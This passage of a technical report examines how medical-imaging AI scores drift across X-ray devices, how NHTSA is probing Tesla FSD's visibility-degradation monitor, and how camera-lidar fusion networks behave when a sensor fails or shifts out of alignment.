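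Scores can also shift downwards. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied another commercial program, ProFound AI, to 22,673 Swiss examinations from three types of machine. The median score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women.

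With a single threshold of 23, the program flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations but only 5.0% of the Philips ones. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens images. A service that looked only at the flagging rate might well have thought the Philips machines had the fewest problems, because 5% is a normal recall rate.

Blum and colleagues then chose a separate threshold for each type of machine: 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. This reduced the share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7% overall, but the program still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on Philips images. Results on new examinations may be worse, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations.

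A new threshold can fully correct a shift in scores only if the examinations keep the same order when ranked by score. If every score falls by ten points, lowering the threshold by ten restores the old decisions. But if scores fall more for cancers than for healthy tissue, some cancers will rank below healthy examinations, and no threshold can separate them. Blum and colleagues suspect the program was trained on too few Philips images, and suggest not using it on such a machine if adjusting the threshold isn't enough.

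### Why a good image can still shift the score

Staff at screening centres regularly X-ray test objects. A typical one is an acrylic block about as thick as a compressed breast, with small fibres, specks and discs that imitate signs of cancer. Staff check whether these details are visible and whether brightness and noise are within limits. This self-test uses a known input and can reveal a failing detector or a badly adjusted X-ray tube.

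But these tests check whether the image is good enough for a person, and a program can respond to changes that make no difference to a person. Suppose a program flags specks that are at least 11 grey levels brighter than their surroundings, and a harmless speck is 10 levels brighter. New software that strengthens fine detail by 20% raises the difference to 12, so the program now flags the examination. A radiologist sees much the same speck, and the test object passes more easily than before. A real network combines thousands of such measurements, and evening out the overall brightness would not undo the sharpening. The Grampian machines all met the national quality standards, yet Mia's recall rate roughly tripled.

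A quality test can also bypass the component that changed. Some tests measure the raw image, before the processing software alters it. These tests will not detect a change in processing, which matters if the screening program receives the processed image.

A more suitable test would be to process a stored set of raw mammograms with both the old and the new software, then compare the AI program's scores. Any difference would have to come from the software, because the women and the X-ray exposures would be identical. A hospital could do this before examining anyone with the new version. But the test would not reveal an ageing detector, because it takes no new X-rays.

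### Radiologists as a second check

In many countries, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel arbitrates when they disagree. Kelly and colleagues propose replacing the second reader with the program. If its scores then shift upwards, it will disagree with the first reader more often. The arbitrators can reject most of the false alarms, which largely protects the women but gives the arbitrators more work. Even without a new shift, arbitration readings rose by 60% in the researchers' simulation on older data, although total reading time fell by 32%.

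A downward shift in scores is harder to notice. If the first reader overlooks a cancer and the program scores the images too low, both results are normal and the case never reaches the panel. The woman loses the second opinion that might have found the cancer. Showing the scores to radiologists doesn't necessarily help. Blum and colleagues warn that a radiologist who reads images from several machines, and doesn't know that images from one of them get low scores, may dismiss a suspicious finding.

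Radiologists have time to think, unlike a driver who receives a warning in traffic. At the London sites, the first human reading typically took place two days after the examination. Radiologists' decisions are also a useful comparison for the program's recall rate, but an imperfect one because human recall rates change too. In the older UK data, first readers recalled 11.8% of women attending for the first time but 5.5% of all women, so a week with many first-time attendees can raise the rate without any fault.

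### How quickly monitoring can reveal a problem

A service can monitor its recall rate without waiting for diagnoses. Suppose that it examines 1,000 women a week and that the program normally recalls 5%, or 50 women. Chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points.

An alarm set three standard deviations above normal will go off at a recall rate of about 7.1%, or 71 recalls a week. If a software update raises the true rate to 8%, the service can expect 80 recalls a week, and the alarm has about an 87% chance of going off in the first week and a 98% chance within two. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in eight years, but real recall rates vary more than chance alone would predict because the mix of women changes from week to week.

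Such an alarm would have worked in Grampian. The lowest monthly recall rate after the update was 23.8% (79 of 332 examinations). The alarm limit for 332 examinations would have been 18.8% even if the normal rate had been 13.2%, the highest monthly rate before the update.

Recall rates do not show how many cancers the program misses. Suppose that the program screens 1,000 women a week, that 8 of them have cancer on average, and that its sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects, falls from 90% to 80%. Average weekly detections would fall from 7.2 to 6.4, but the weekly count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The accumulated shortfall would reach two standard deviations of the accumulated count after 45 weeks and three after about two years.

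Counting misses is more efficient than counting detections. If the service knew about every cancer, it would expect the program's misses over ten weeks to rise from 8 to 16, a difference of about three standard deviations. The service can run an early version of this check by counting the confirmed cancers that the first reader found and the program failed to flag, but this count leaves out any cancer that both missed.

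Those cancers may be found only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, which in the UK is three years later. This delay affects estimates of how many cancers a program detects. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for 39 months and found that Google's program detected 91.3% of the cancers found at the original screening, but 54.1% when they included cancers diagnosed later.

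A cancer diagnosed later may not have been visible at the time of screening, so the program didn't necessarily make a mistake. Specialists in Grampian therefore reviewed the earlier mammograms of women diagnosed between screenings. After delays during the COVID-19 pandemic, they had reviewed 86 of 156 cases and found no visible lesion in 68 of the 86. An audit like this gives the best evidence about missed cancers, but it may take years of examinations to reveal a fault.

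### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked how hospitals and manufacturers monitor AI devices, but most of its own proposals are not final. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked which measurements they use, what triggers closer investigation, how they respond when performance declines and how they balance automated monitoring with expert review. It listed changes in data inputs among the possible causes of drift and noted that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The document, which FDA says is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, was open for comment until December 1, 2025.

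The FDA had already published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft recommends that manufacturers plan how they will identify and respond to changes in performance after a device goes on sale. Its recommendations are not binding. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said the agency was reviewing comments and planned a final version (MedTech Dive, 2026). One FDA list of planned guidance puts the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels.

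The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving generative AI devices, which produce text or images, in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The idea comes from an August 2026 discussion paper, which is open for comment until October 19. The paper sets no regulatory requirements, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes.

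The rules on changing an approved device apply more directly to resetting a threshold. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. The FDA issued final but non-binding guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a change outside the plan, or one that fails its acceptance criteria, requires a new submission. A manufacturer could presumably include new thresholds for updated X-ray machines in such a plan, but would have to specify the tests and acceptable results in advance.

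## Tesla's camera-only driving system in glare and fog

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is an optional driver-assistance system in Tesla cars. It steers, accelerates and brakes, including on city streets, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. FSD uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. Its software finds the road, traffic signs, vehicles and pedestrians in the images and uses this information to plan a path.

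The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, with FSD on during or shortly before the crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla with 24 requests, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. This excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. Because the problem was environmental rather than a broken camera, the cameras would presumably have passed a test-chart check the next morning, and only a check that runs during the drive can detect this kind of problem.

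### What glare and fog do to an image

Each pixel of a camera collects light for a fraction of a second and records the brightness as a number with an upper limit. Suppose the limit is 255, a dark car ahead measures 40 and the road around it measures 80. When the sun is low, light scatters in the lens and on the glass in front of it, which brightens the whole picture. If this adds 200 everywhere, the car measures 240 and the road measures 255, because 280 is above the limit, so the difference between them shrinks from 40 to 15. If the glare adds 300, both measure 255 and the car can't be distinguished from the road in the image.

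Cutting the exposure to a quarter changes the last two values to 85 and 95, which makes the car visible again. But the car is only 10 levels darker than the road, and random noise in the image can hide such a small difference.

Fog and dust work differently. The particles scatter light from the car away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. A standard formula gives the brightness I that reaches the camera from an object at distance d:

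I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

Here J is the object's brightness close up, A is the brightness of the fog and β measures how dense the fog is. The difference in brightness between the object and the fog behind it is (J − A) · e^(−βd), which shrinks exponentially with distance. With β = 0.03 per metre, a car that is 100 levels darker than the fog close up is 22 levels darker at 50 metres, 5 at 100 metres and 1 at 150 metres. Software can stretch the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies the noise.

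A car hidden by glare or fog can produce almost the same camera image as an empty road, so the driving software may be confident that the road ahead is empty.

### Why a camera-only car needs a monitor

Tesla's cars used to have a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. Fog and dust have little effect on radar, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, so it can still detect a vehicle that a camera misses. Tesla stopped fitting the radar in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), and later turned it off in older cars.

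During this change, Tesla developed software to detect when the cameras' view had become too poor, and sent it to new and existing cars as an update. NHTSA calls it the degradation detection system. The regulator's public documents don't give Tesla's reasons for adding it, but in a car with one type of sensor, the same fog can affect all the system's data about the road ahead. The car then needs some way to detect this common-cause failure and alert the driver, who is the fallback.

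Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the removal of radar by saying that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. When a radar and a camera disagree, the software has to choose between them, and a coarse radar that registers a metal sign above the road as an obstacle can cause needless braking. Musk also argued that people drive with only their eyes and brains. The signal-to-noise argument could well be right for clear weather, but it is much weaker in fog, where the camera has almost no signal. In private messages that Electrek published, Musk accepted that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek's editor disputes.

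### What the regulator has found

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on October 17, 2024. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes and covers about 2.4 million vehicles. In one, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*.

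On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with the death toll still at one, and announces an analysis of six more incidents that may be related.

In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026, the investigation's focus moved to the monitor, which allegedly fails to detect when the system is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately.

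In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or the car gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes with missing or late alerts. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the monitor failed together, as one would expect if both use the same images. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the monitor's logic.

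NHTSA can't tell from these crashes how often the monitor fails, because when a warning works, the driver takes over and there is usually no crash to report. Even a monitor that caught 95% of degraded conditions would look bad in a collection of crash reports. To estimate a failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD drives in such conditions and how often the monitor then works.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. Tesla apparently didn't claim an effect on the other six, though its finding doesn't rule one out. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars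 had it.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. In a separate audit of late crash reports, NHTSA (2025) said Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which Tesla said it had fixed.

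The letter of July 2026 contains many more questions than findings. The table separates the two.

| Subject | What NHTSA had reported by March 2026 | What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Missing, or only immediately before impact, in the crashes reviewed | How much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, its detection, the alert and the disengagement of FSD |
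| Updated monitor | May have affected three of nine crashes, by Tesla's analysis | Which crashed cars had the newer software, and how many errors it makes |
| Number of crashes | Nine, with possible under-reporting | Details of every crash in reduced visibility with FSD on in the last 15 seconds |
| Glare | Tesla says that a new camera technique eliminates the problem | How the technique works, and whether it would have helped in each crash |
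| Removal of radar | Tesla moved to cameras alone from mid-2021 | All material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" |

The last item attracted the most press attention. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and Electrek says it does not know the contents. Electrek guesses from the title that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects situations that cameras miss. NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect.

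### The monitor as a classifier

The July letter also gives the best public indication of how the monitor works. In it, NHTSA names two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust, and the detection threshold. It also asks for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers a detection.

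These are questions about a trained classifier. In such a monitor, a network trained on images labelled as degraded or clear gives each new image a score, and the software reports degradation when the score is above the threshold. Every decision then falls into one of four groups, and NHTSA asks for the count of each:

| | The view is degraded | The view is clear |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor reports degradation** | True positive | False positive (a false alarm) |
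| **The monitor reports nothing** | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

A learned monitor can have the same weakness as the system it checks. If its training images include plenty of fog but little dust, it may give a dust cloud too low a degradation score. Whoever labels the images also has to decide how much haze counts as degraded. A threshold based on how the image looks to a person may not match the point at which the driving software starts to miss cars.

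NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds after changing how it processes camera data. Such a change could shift the monitor's scores, much as the X-ray software update in Grampian shifted the breast-screening program's scores.

### Why most alerts can be false

The following example is invented, because Tesla's real error counts are not public. Suppose that 1 minute of driving in 1,000 is degraded. The monitor catches 95% of the degraded minutes and falsely flags 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving:

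- 100 minutes are degraded, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 minutes are clear, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

The share of alerts that are true is 95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%. The monitor raises a false alert in only 1% of clear minutes, but there are 999 clear minutes for every degraded one. A driver would get a false alert about every 100 minutes and a true one about every 17.5 hours.

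The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. How much this costs depends on how well the scores separate clear from degraded minutes. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same width, placed so that one threshold gives the 95% and 1% above. Stricter thresholds then have these effects per 100,000 minutes:

| False-alarm rate in clear minutes | False alerts | Degraded minutes caught | Degraded minutes missed | Share of alerts that are true |
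|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 81 | 19 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 60 | 40 | 86% |

To make most alerts true, the developers have to accept several times as many misses. The safest threshold depends partly on the driver. If constant false alarms teach a driver to ignore half of all alerts, the first setting leads to a takeover in only about 48 of the 100 degraded minutes. The second leads to 81 if the driver still responds to every alert, so a monitor that detects fewer degraded minutes can be safer. A monitor that distinguishes degraded minutes from normal ones more accurately would be better than either setting, but it requires better training data or information from another source.

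NHTSA evidently has this trade-off in mind. It asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking or slowing they cause, and to say whether the monitor missed more real cases afterward. The request implies that a detection can slow the car as well as alert the driver, so a false alarm may also surprise drivers behind.

The software can also reduce false alarms by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for two seconds, which would filter out a brief flash of sun between trees. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), however, the car travels 60 metres in that time.

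### Handing over to the driver

An alert is useful only if the driver has time to act on it. If a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 30 metres per second and the driver needs 2 seconds to react, the car covers 60 metres before the brakes engage. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 metres. The driver therefore needs about 124 metres, or a little over 4 seconds' warning. With 1 second's warning, the car hits the stopped vehicle before the driver begins to brake.

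In the fog from the earlier example, a dark vehicle 124 metres away differs from its background by only about 2 brightness levels. A monitor that responds only when an obstacle appears will be too late, so it has to respond to the fog, preferably before the car enters it. This is why NHTSA asks when the poor visibility first came into view and not just when the alert sounded.

According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its audible chime. The agency asks why Tesla did this and whether the company tested how the change affects drivers' ability to recognise and respond to the need to intervene. It does not say that the change caused a crash. The change can't have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023, before the update.

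A milder alert could be justified if most alerts are false, because a red warning with a chime would annoy drivers and might teach them to ignore other warnings too. But the drivers who most need the alert are those looking away from the screen, and they can hear a chime but can't see a yellow symbol. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether this reasoning influenced the decision.

An attentive driver still needs an alert in fog, because the driver can see the fog but not how well the software is working in it. After many foggy drives without trouble, a driver may reasonably believe that FSD can handle fog, and nothing on the road would show when it no longer can. Low sun can dazzle the driver and the cameras at the same time, leaving the driver with the same problem as the system they are meant to take over from.

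Drivers also pay less attention when a system works well most of the time, which Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) calls automation complacency. NHTSA wrote in its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), that drivers in the four original crashes may not have known that they had to judge whether conditions were suitable for FSD. The agency also asked Tesla for separate counts of visual alerts, alerts that were both visual and audible, and alerts that the car never showed to the driver.

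### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, Newsday reported in its coverage of a separate NHTSA investigation. On this view, the driver is still the last safeguard when an alert is missed, because the driver should have been watching anyway.

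Some of the company's publicity makes that harder to argue. In the July letter, Tesla is asked whether each of 15 public examples, most of them posts by Tesla or Musk, implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions. In another, Musk wrote that FSD can operate in all conditions, replying to a post with a video that mentioned problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla may have an answer to these questions, and its website carries a footnote saying that the driver must actively supervise FSD.

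Tesla's answer to glare is a technique it calls direct photon counting. Tesla described it as a breakthrough on an earnings call in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to a second NHTSA document from March 2026, which closed the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results.

If the phrase means that the software uses the sensor's raw values instead of a finished picture, some improvement is plausible. A raw value may have 4,096 possible levels where the picture has 256, so a difference of half a level in the picture, which rounding could erase, would be 8 levels in the raw data. But raw data can't restore detail in a pixel that has reached its physical limit, or recover light that fog scattered before it reached the lens. The claim as NHTSA reports it concerns only glare, so even if it is entirely correct, fog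 and dust remain problems.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to permanently withhold the marked parts of its first response, including its analysis of how effective FSD is, saying competitors could use them. In August 2025, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality for an entire later response, so no public version exists.

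Tesla's answers to the July 2026 questions were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, driver alerts and false detections. The error counts for the two pieces of monitoring software were still due on August 12.

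An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that schedule, the Tesla analysis would finish by about September 2027. Digital Trends described the investigation in October 2026 but reported no outcome.

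## Cameras and lidar combined, when one of them fails

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by sending out a short pulse of laser light and timing its reflection. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a pulse that returns after a third of a microsecond has travelled about 100 metres out and back, and the object is about 50 metres away. Repeating this in all directions produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points on the surfaces around the car.

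A camera records colour and fine detail, but software has to estimate distances from the image. Lidar measures distance directly and supplies its own light, so it works at night, but it can't tell a red traffic light from a green one. Fog and snow also scatter its laser pulses, and in rain some objects reflect too little light for it to detect.

### Why two sensors may not be redundant

A common way to combine the sensors is to place their data on bird's-eye-view grids, which map the surroundings as seen from above. Lidar points are easy to place because the sensor measures their positions. For the cameras, a network estimates how far away each part of the image is and places that part's features (numbers that describe what it contains) in the matching cells. Later layers use both the lidar and camera grids to draw three-dimensional boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians.

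Combining cameras and lidar provides redundancy only if the network can work with either sensor alone. Suppose each sensor is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the other. A network that can use either one lacks usable input only when both are out, which is 0.01% of the time. A network that needs both lacks usable input 1.99% of the time, about twice as often as a network that uses a single sensor.

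Researchers usually test such networks on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras and one lidar. The main score, mean average precision (mAP), ranges from 0 to 100 and is high if a network finds most objects and reports few that don't exist. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true one. The score averages over four such distances, from 0.5 to 4 metres, and over ten types of object.

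### The BEVFusion experiments

In the leading camera-lidar networks before 2022, lidar points determined which parts of the camera images the network used. If the lidar received no reflection from a pedestrian, the network ignored the pedestrian's pixels, however clear the picture was. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) described this dependence and proposed a network with separate camera and lidar streams. Each stream builds its own bird's-eye-view map, and the network then combines the two maps.

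To simulate a damaged lidar, the researchers cut its field of view from 360 degrees to 180 or 120. In another test, they deleted the lidar points on randomly chosen objects. The table lists the mAP of BEVFusion, of TransFusion, an earlier network that also combines cameras and lidar, and of TransFusion's lidar-only version.

| Condition | Lidar only | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 64.9 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
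| Lidar covers 180° | 27.8 | 31.1 | 46.4 |
| Lidar covers 120° | 19.0 | 21.0 | 41.5 |
| Points missing on some objects, ordinary training | 34.6 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| Points missing on some objects, training included such failures | – | 37.2 | 50.3 |

With the lidar limited to a 120-degree field of view, TransFusion was barely better than lidar alone, although all six cameras still worked. BEVFusion kept about twice as much accuracy as TransFusion. Camera failures reduced accuracy far less, and BEVFusion still scored 65.1 with only the front camera working.

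The paper's headline gain of 15.7 to 28.9 points is less impressive than it sounds because it compares BEVFusion, trained on data with missing points, with lidar-only networks that had no such training. Against TransFusion with the same training, the gain was 13.1 points.

The lidar still partly worked in these tests. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the published BEVFusion code with no lidar data, and it scored 0.0. With a 120-degree lidar it scored 21.1, half the original result, probably because Liang and colleagues had also trained their network on narrowed scans, while the later test used the ordinary version. Separate streams apparently let the network learn from failures, which TransFusion did not manage, but they helped little without that training.

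A simplified example shows how a network with six working cameras can score zero. Suppose it has learned to estimate distance as 0.9 times the lidar value plus 0.1 times the camera value, because lidar is more accurate. For an object at 40 metres, both values are about 40, and so is the estimate. If the lidar fails and reads 0, the estimate drops to 4 metres, even though the camera value is still right. Real networks combine thousands of features instead of two distances, but an empty lidar map is still unlike the data they were trained on.

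### Newer tests with missing sensors

Park and colleagues compared eleven existing networks with their own, MoME. The table shows a selection, again in mAP.

| Network | All working | No lidar | No cameras | Lidar covers 120° | Mud on the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | unaffected | 0.0 | unaffected | 14.3 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.2 | 0.0 | unaffected | 15.7 | unaffected |
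| BEVFusion | 67.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 21.1 | 65.3 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 65.0 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

When its lidar fails, BEVFusion does worse than DETR3D, which uses only cameras. CMT and MoME do better because their training included missing sensors. Even so, their scores fall by about 40% without the lidar, and by little more than 10% without all six cameras. The smaller drop doesn't mean a car could drive without cameras, because the score leaves out much of what they are for. It covers ten types of object, including cones and barriers but not traffic lights.

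MoME has three decoders, which turn features into boxes. One uses lidar, one uses cameras and one uses both. A small router network picks a decoder for each possible object. When Park and colleagues instead picked the decoder with the highest confidence, the score with all sensors working fell to 33.4. A decoder with poor data can have higher confidence than one with good data, so confidence was as unreliable here as in the drifting classifier at the start of this report.

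The router is good at detecting a missing sensor. Without lidar it sends 92% of objects to the camera decoder, and without cameras it sends all of them to the lidar decoder. But in simulated fog, snow and glare it sends 94% to 99% to the combined decoder, much as it does in clear conditions. Combining two poor views may well be the best choice in fog, but the router's choices therefore can't be used to detect poor visibility.

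Newer tests still show the problem. Without lidar, BEVFusion again scored 0.0 in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), as did a second network of the same name from MIT. In *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026), the MIT version scored 1.1.

Some results agree less well. In a test where half the objects lose their lidar points, the MIT network scored 63.2 in Park and colleagues' table and 34.3 in Zhang and colleagues'. The two teams may have removed the points or trained the network differently. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns that published results use different corruption methods, severity levels and trained models, and bases its claims only on networks its researchers reran themselves. A car maker should also rerun the networks itself before choosing one.

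### Training with sensors removed

The usual remedy is to hide one sensor's data at random during training, a method called modality dropout. A network that always has lidar during training may not learn camera features that are sufficient on their own. When the lidar data are missing, it can reduce its error only by using the cameras. Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar in a quarter of examples and the cameras in another quarter. They compared several ways of training the MIT version of BEVFusion and included their own modified version, Grace-BEV.

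| Network and training | All working | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, ordinary training | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Original network, sensors removed at random | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Grace-BEV, all parts trained together | 41.6 | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| Grace-BEV, trained in stages | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

In the second row, modality dropout lowered performance by almost 11 points with all sensors working. It also made the network worse without cameras, one of the situations it was meant to prepare for. This suggests that the training went badly, and that robustness does not require such a loss. The researchers avoided the loss by training in stages. They first trained a camera-only stream, then trained the rest of the network to combine it with lidar, and finally adjusted all the parts together.

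Essl and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy when all sensors worked. They kept the parts that process raw sensor data fixed and trained the later layers on a mix of inputs from both sensors, from lidar alone and from cameras alone. With all sensors working, mAP rose from 66.9 to 67.4, while a broader score fell from 70.3 to 69.7. Without lidar, mAP rose from 1.1 to 20.0, still far below Grace-BEV.

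Training helps a network handle only the sensor failures included in that training. Zhang and colleagues' network scored 5.2 without lidar when they had removed only cameras during training, and 34.8 without cameras when they had removed only lidar.

Sensors can also drop out for a moment and return. *ModalPatch* (2026) handles this by predicting the missing features from earlier moments, which raised mAP by 4.7 points on average when 10% of the data were missing. This can cover the brief gaps caused by a loose connection, but the prediction becomes less useful the longer the sensor is gone.

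Training can't replace the information lost when lidar fails. Without lidar, Grace-BEV scores 32.8, almost the same as the 32.6 its camera-only stream achieves by itself. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its network keeps 67.3% of its mAP without lidar and claims that this preserves essential safety margins. The percentage alone doesn't support that claim, because missing a nearby child can lower the score by the same amount as missing a distant cone. A network that has lost lidar is probably more useful for pulling over safely than for continuing the trip.

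### When the sensors shift out of alignment

To combine the sensors' data, the software needs the lidar's exact position and angle relative to each camera. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) notes that engineers typically measure this alignment once and then treat it as constant, although vibration and repeated heating and cooling gradually change it. This drift can occur even when each sensor works perfectly.

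If the lidar has turned by 0.5 degrees relative to the camera, the software will misplace an object 50 metres away by

50 m × tan(0.5°) = 0.44 m,

roughly the width of a pedestrian. The lidar points from the pedestrian then fall on the background in the image. At 100 metres the error is 0.87 metres. A sideways shift of the sensor by 2 centimetres, by contrast, causes an error of only 2 centimetres at any distance.

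Essl and colleagues measured the effect of simulated misalignment using the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. On a scale of 0 to 100, their network's score fell from 69.7 to 59.2 at the mildest of three levels and to 44.1 at the most severe. With lidar alone it scored 69.6. A car that detected the misalignment might therefore locate objects better by ignoring its cameras, provided the cameras, not the lidar, had moved.

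A car can look for misalignment in its own data, without a test target. Where the lidar distance jumps, such as at the edge of a parked van, the camera image usually has an edge too. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that shifts the assumed alignment slightly in different directions. If the edges match better after a shift, the alignment is probably wrong.

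Tahiraj and colleagues train two small networks to describe each patch of the scene, one from the image and one from the lidar. They create misaligned examples by rotating and shifting real lidar data. Training pushes the two descriptions of a patch to be similar when the data are aligned and to differ by at least a fixed margin m when they are not. It does this by minimising D² for aligned examples and max(0, m − D)² for misaligned ones, where D is the difference between the descriptions. A classifier then decides whether the sensors are aligned. The method is six times as fast as the existing one, so a car could run it continuously.

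Many of these checks depend on edges, lines or texture, which an empty road in fog may not provide. The checks also compare one sensor only with another, so they can't easily show which one has moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) addresses this by comparing the lidar with the car's own motion. When a car drives straight ahead, a lamp post should appear to move straight backwards. If the lidar has turned by 0.5 degrees, the post will seem to move 0.44 metres sideways over 50 metres of driving. The method detects rotations but not sideways shifts, because a lidar that has only shifted sideways still shows the post moving straight back.

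Camera and lidar data can also agree when the lidar has an error. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, tested six lidars of the same model on precisely machined aluminium rigs. Some beams pointed slightly higher or lower than the factory data stated. Ordinary calibration compensated by estimating a slightly wrong position for the lidar, so the camera and lidar data still matched well. The estimated position was on average 7.57 mm from the true one, and 3.04 mm after the researchers corrected the beam angles. When they swapped two lidars between rigs, the error moved with the lidar.

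A second camera doesn't necessarily reveal such an error. A fault inside the lidar distorts its alignment with both cameras in the same way, so the distortion cancels out when the software compares the two alignments, just as shared drift does between identical gas sensors. The errors in this experiment were only millimetres, too small to endanger a car by themselves, but a larger error would be hidden in the same way.

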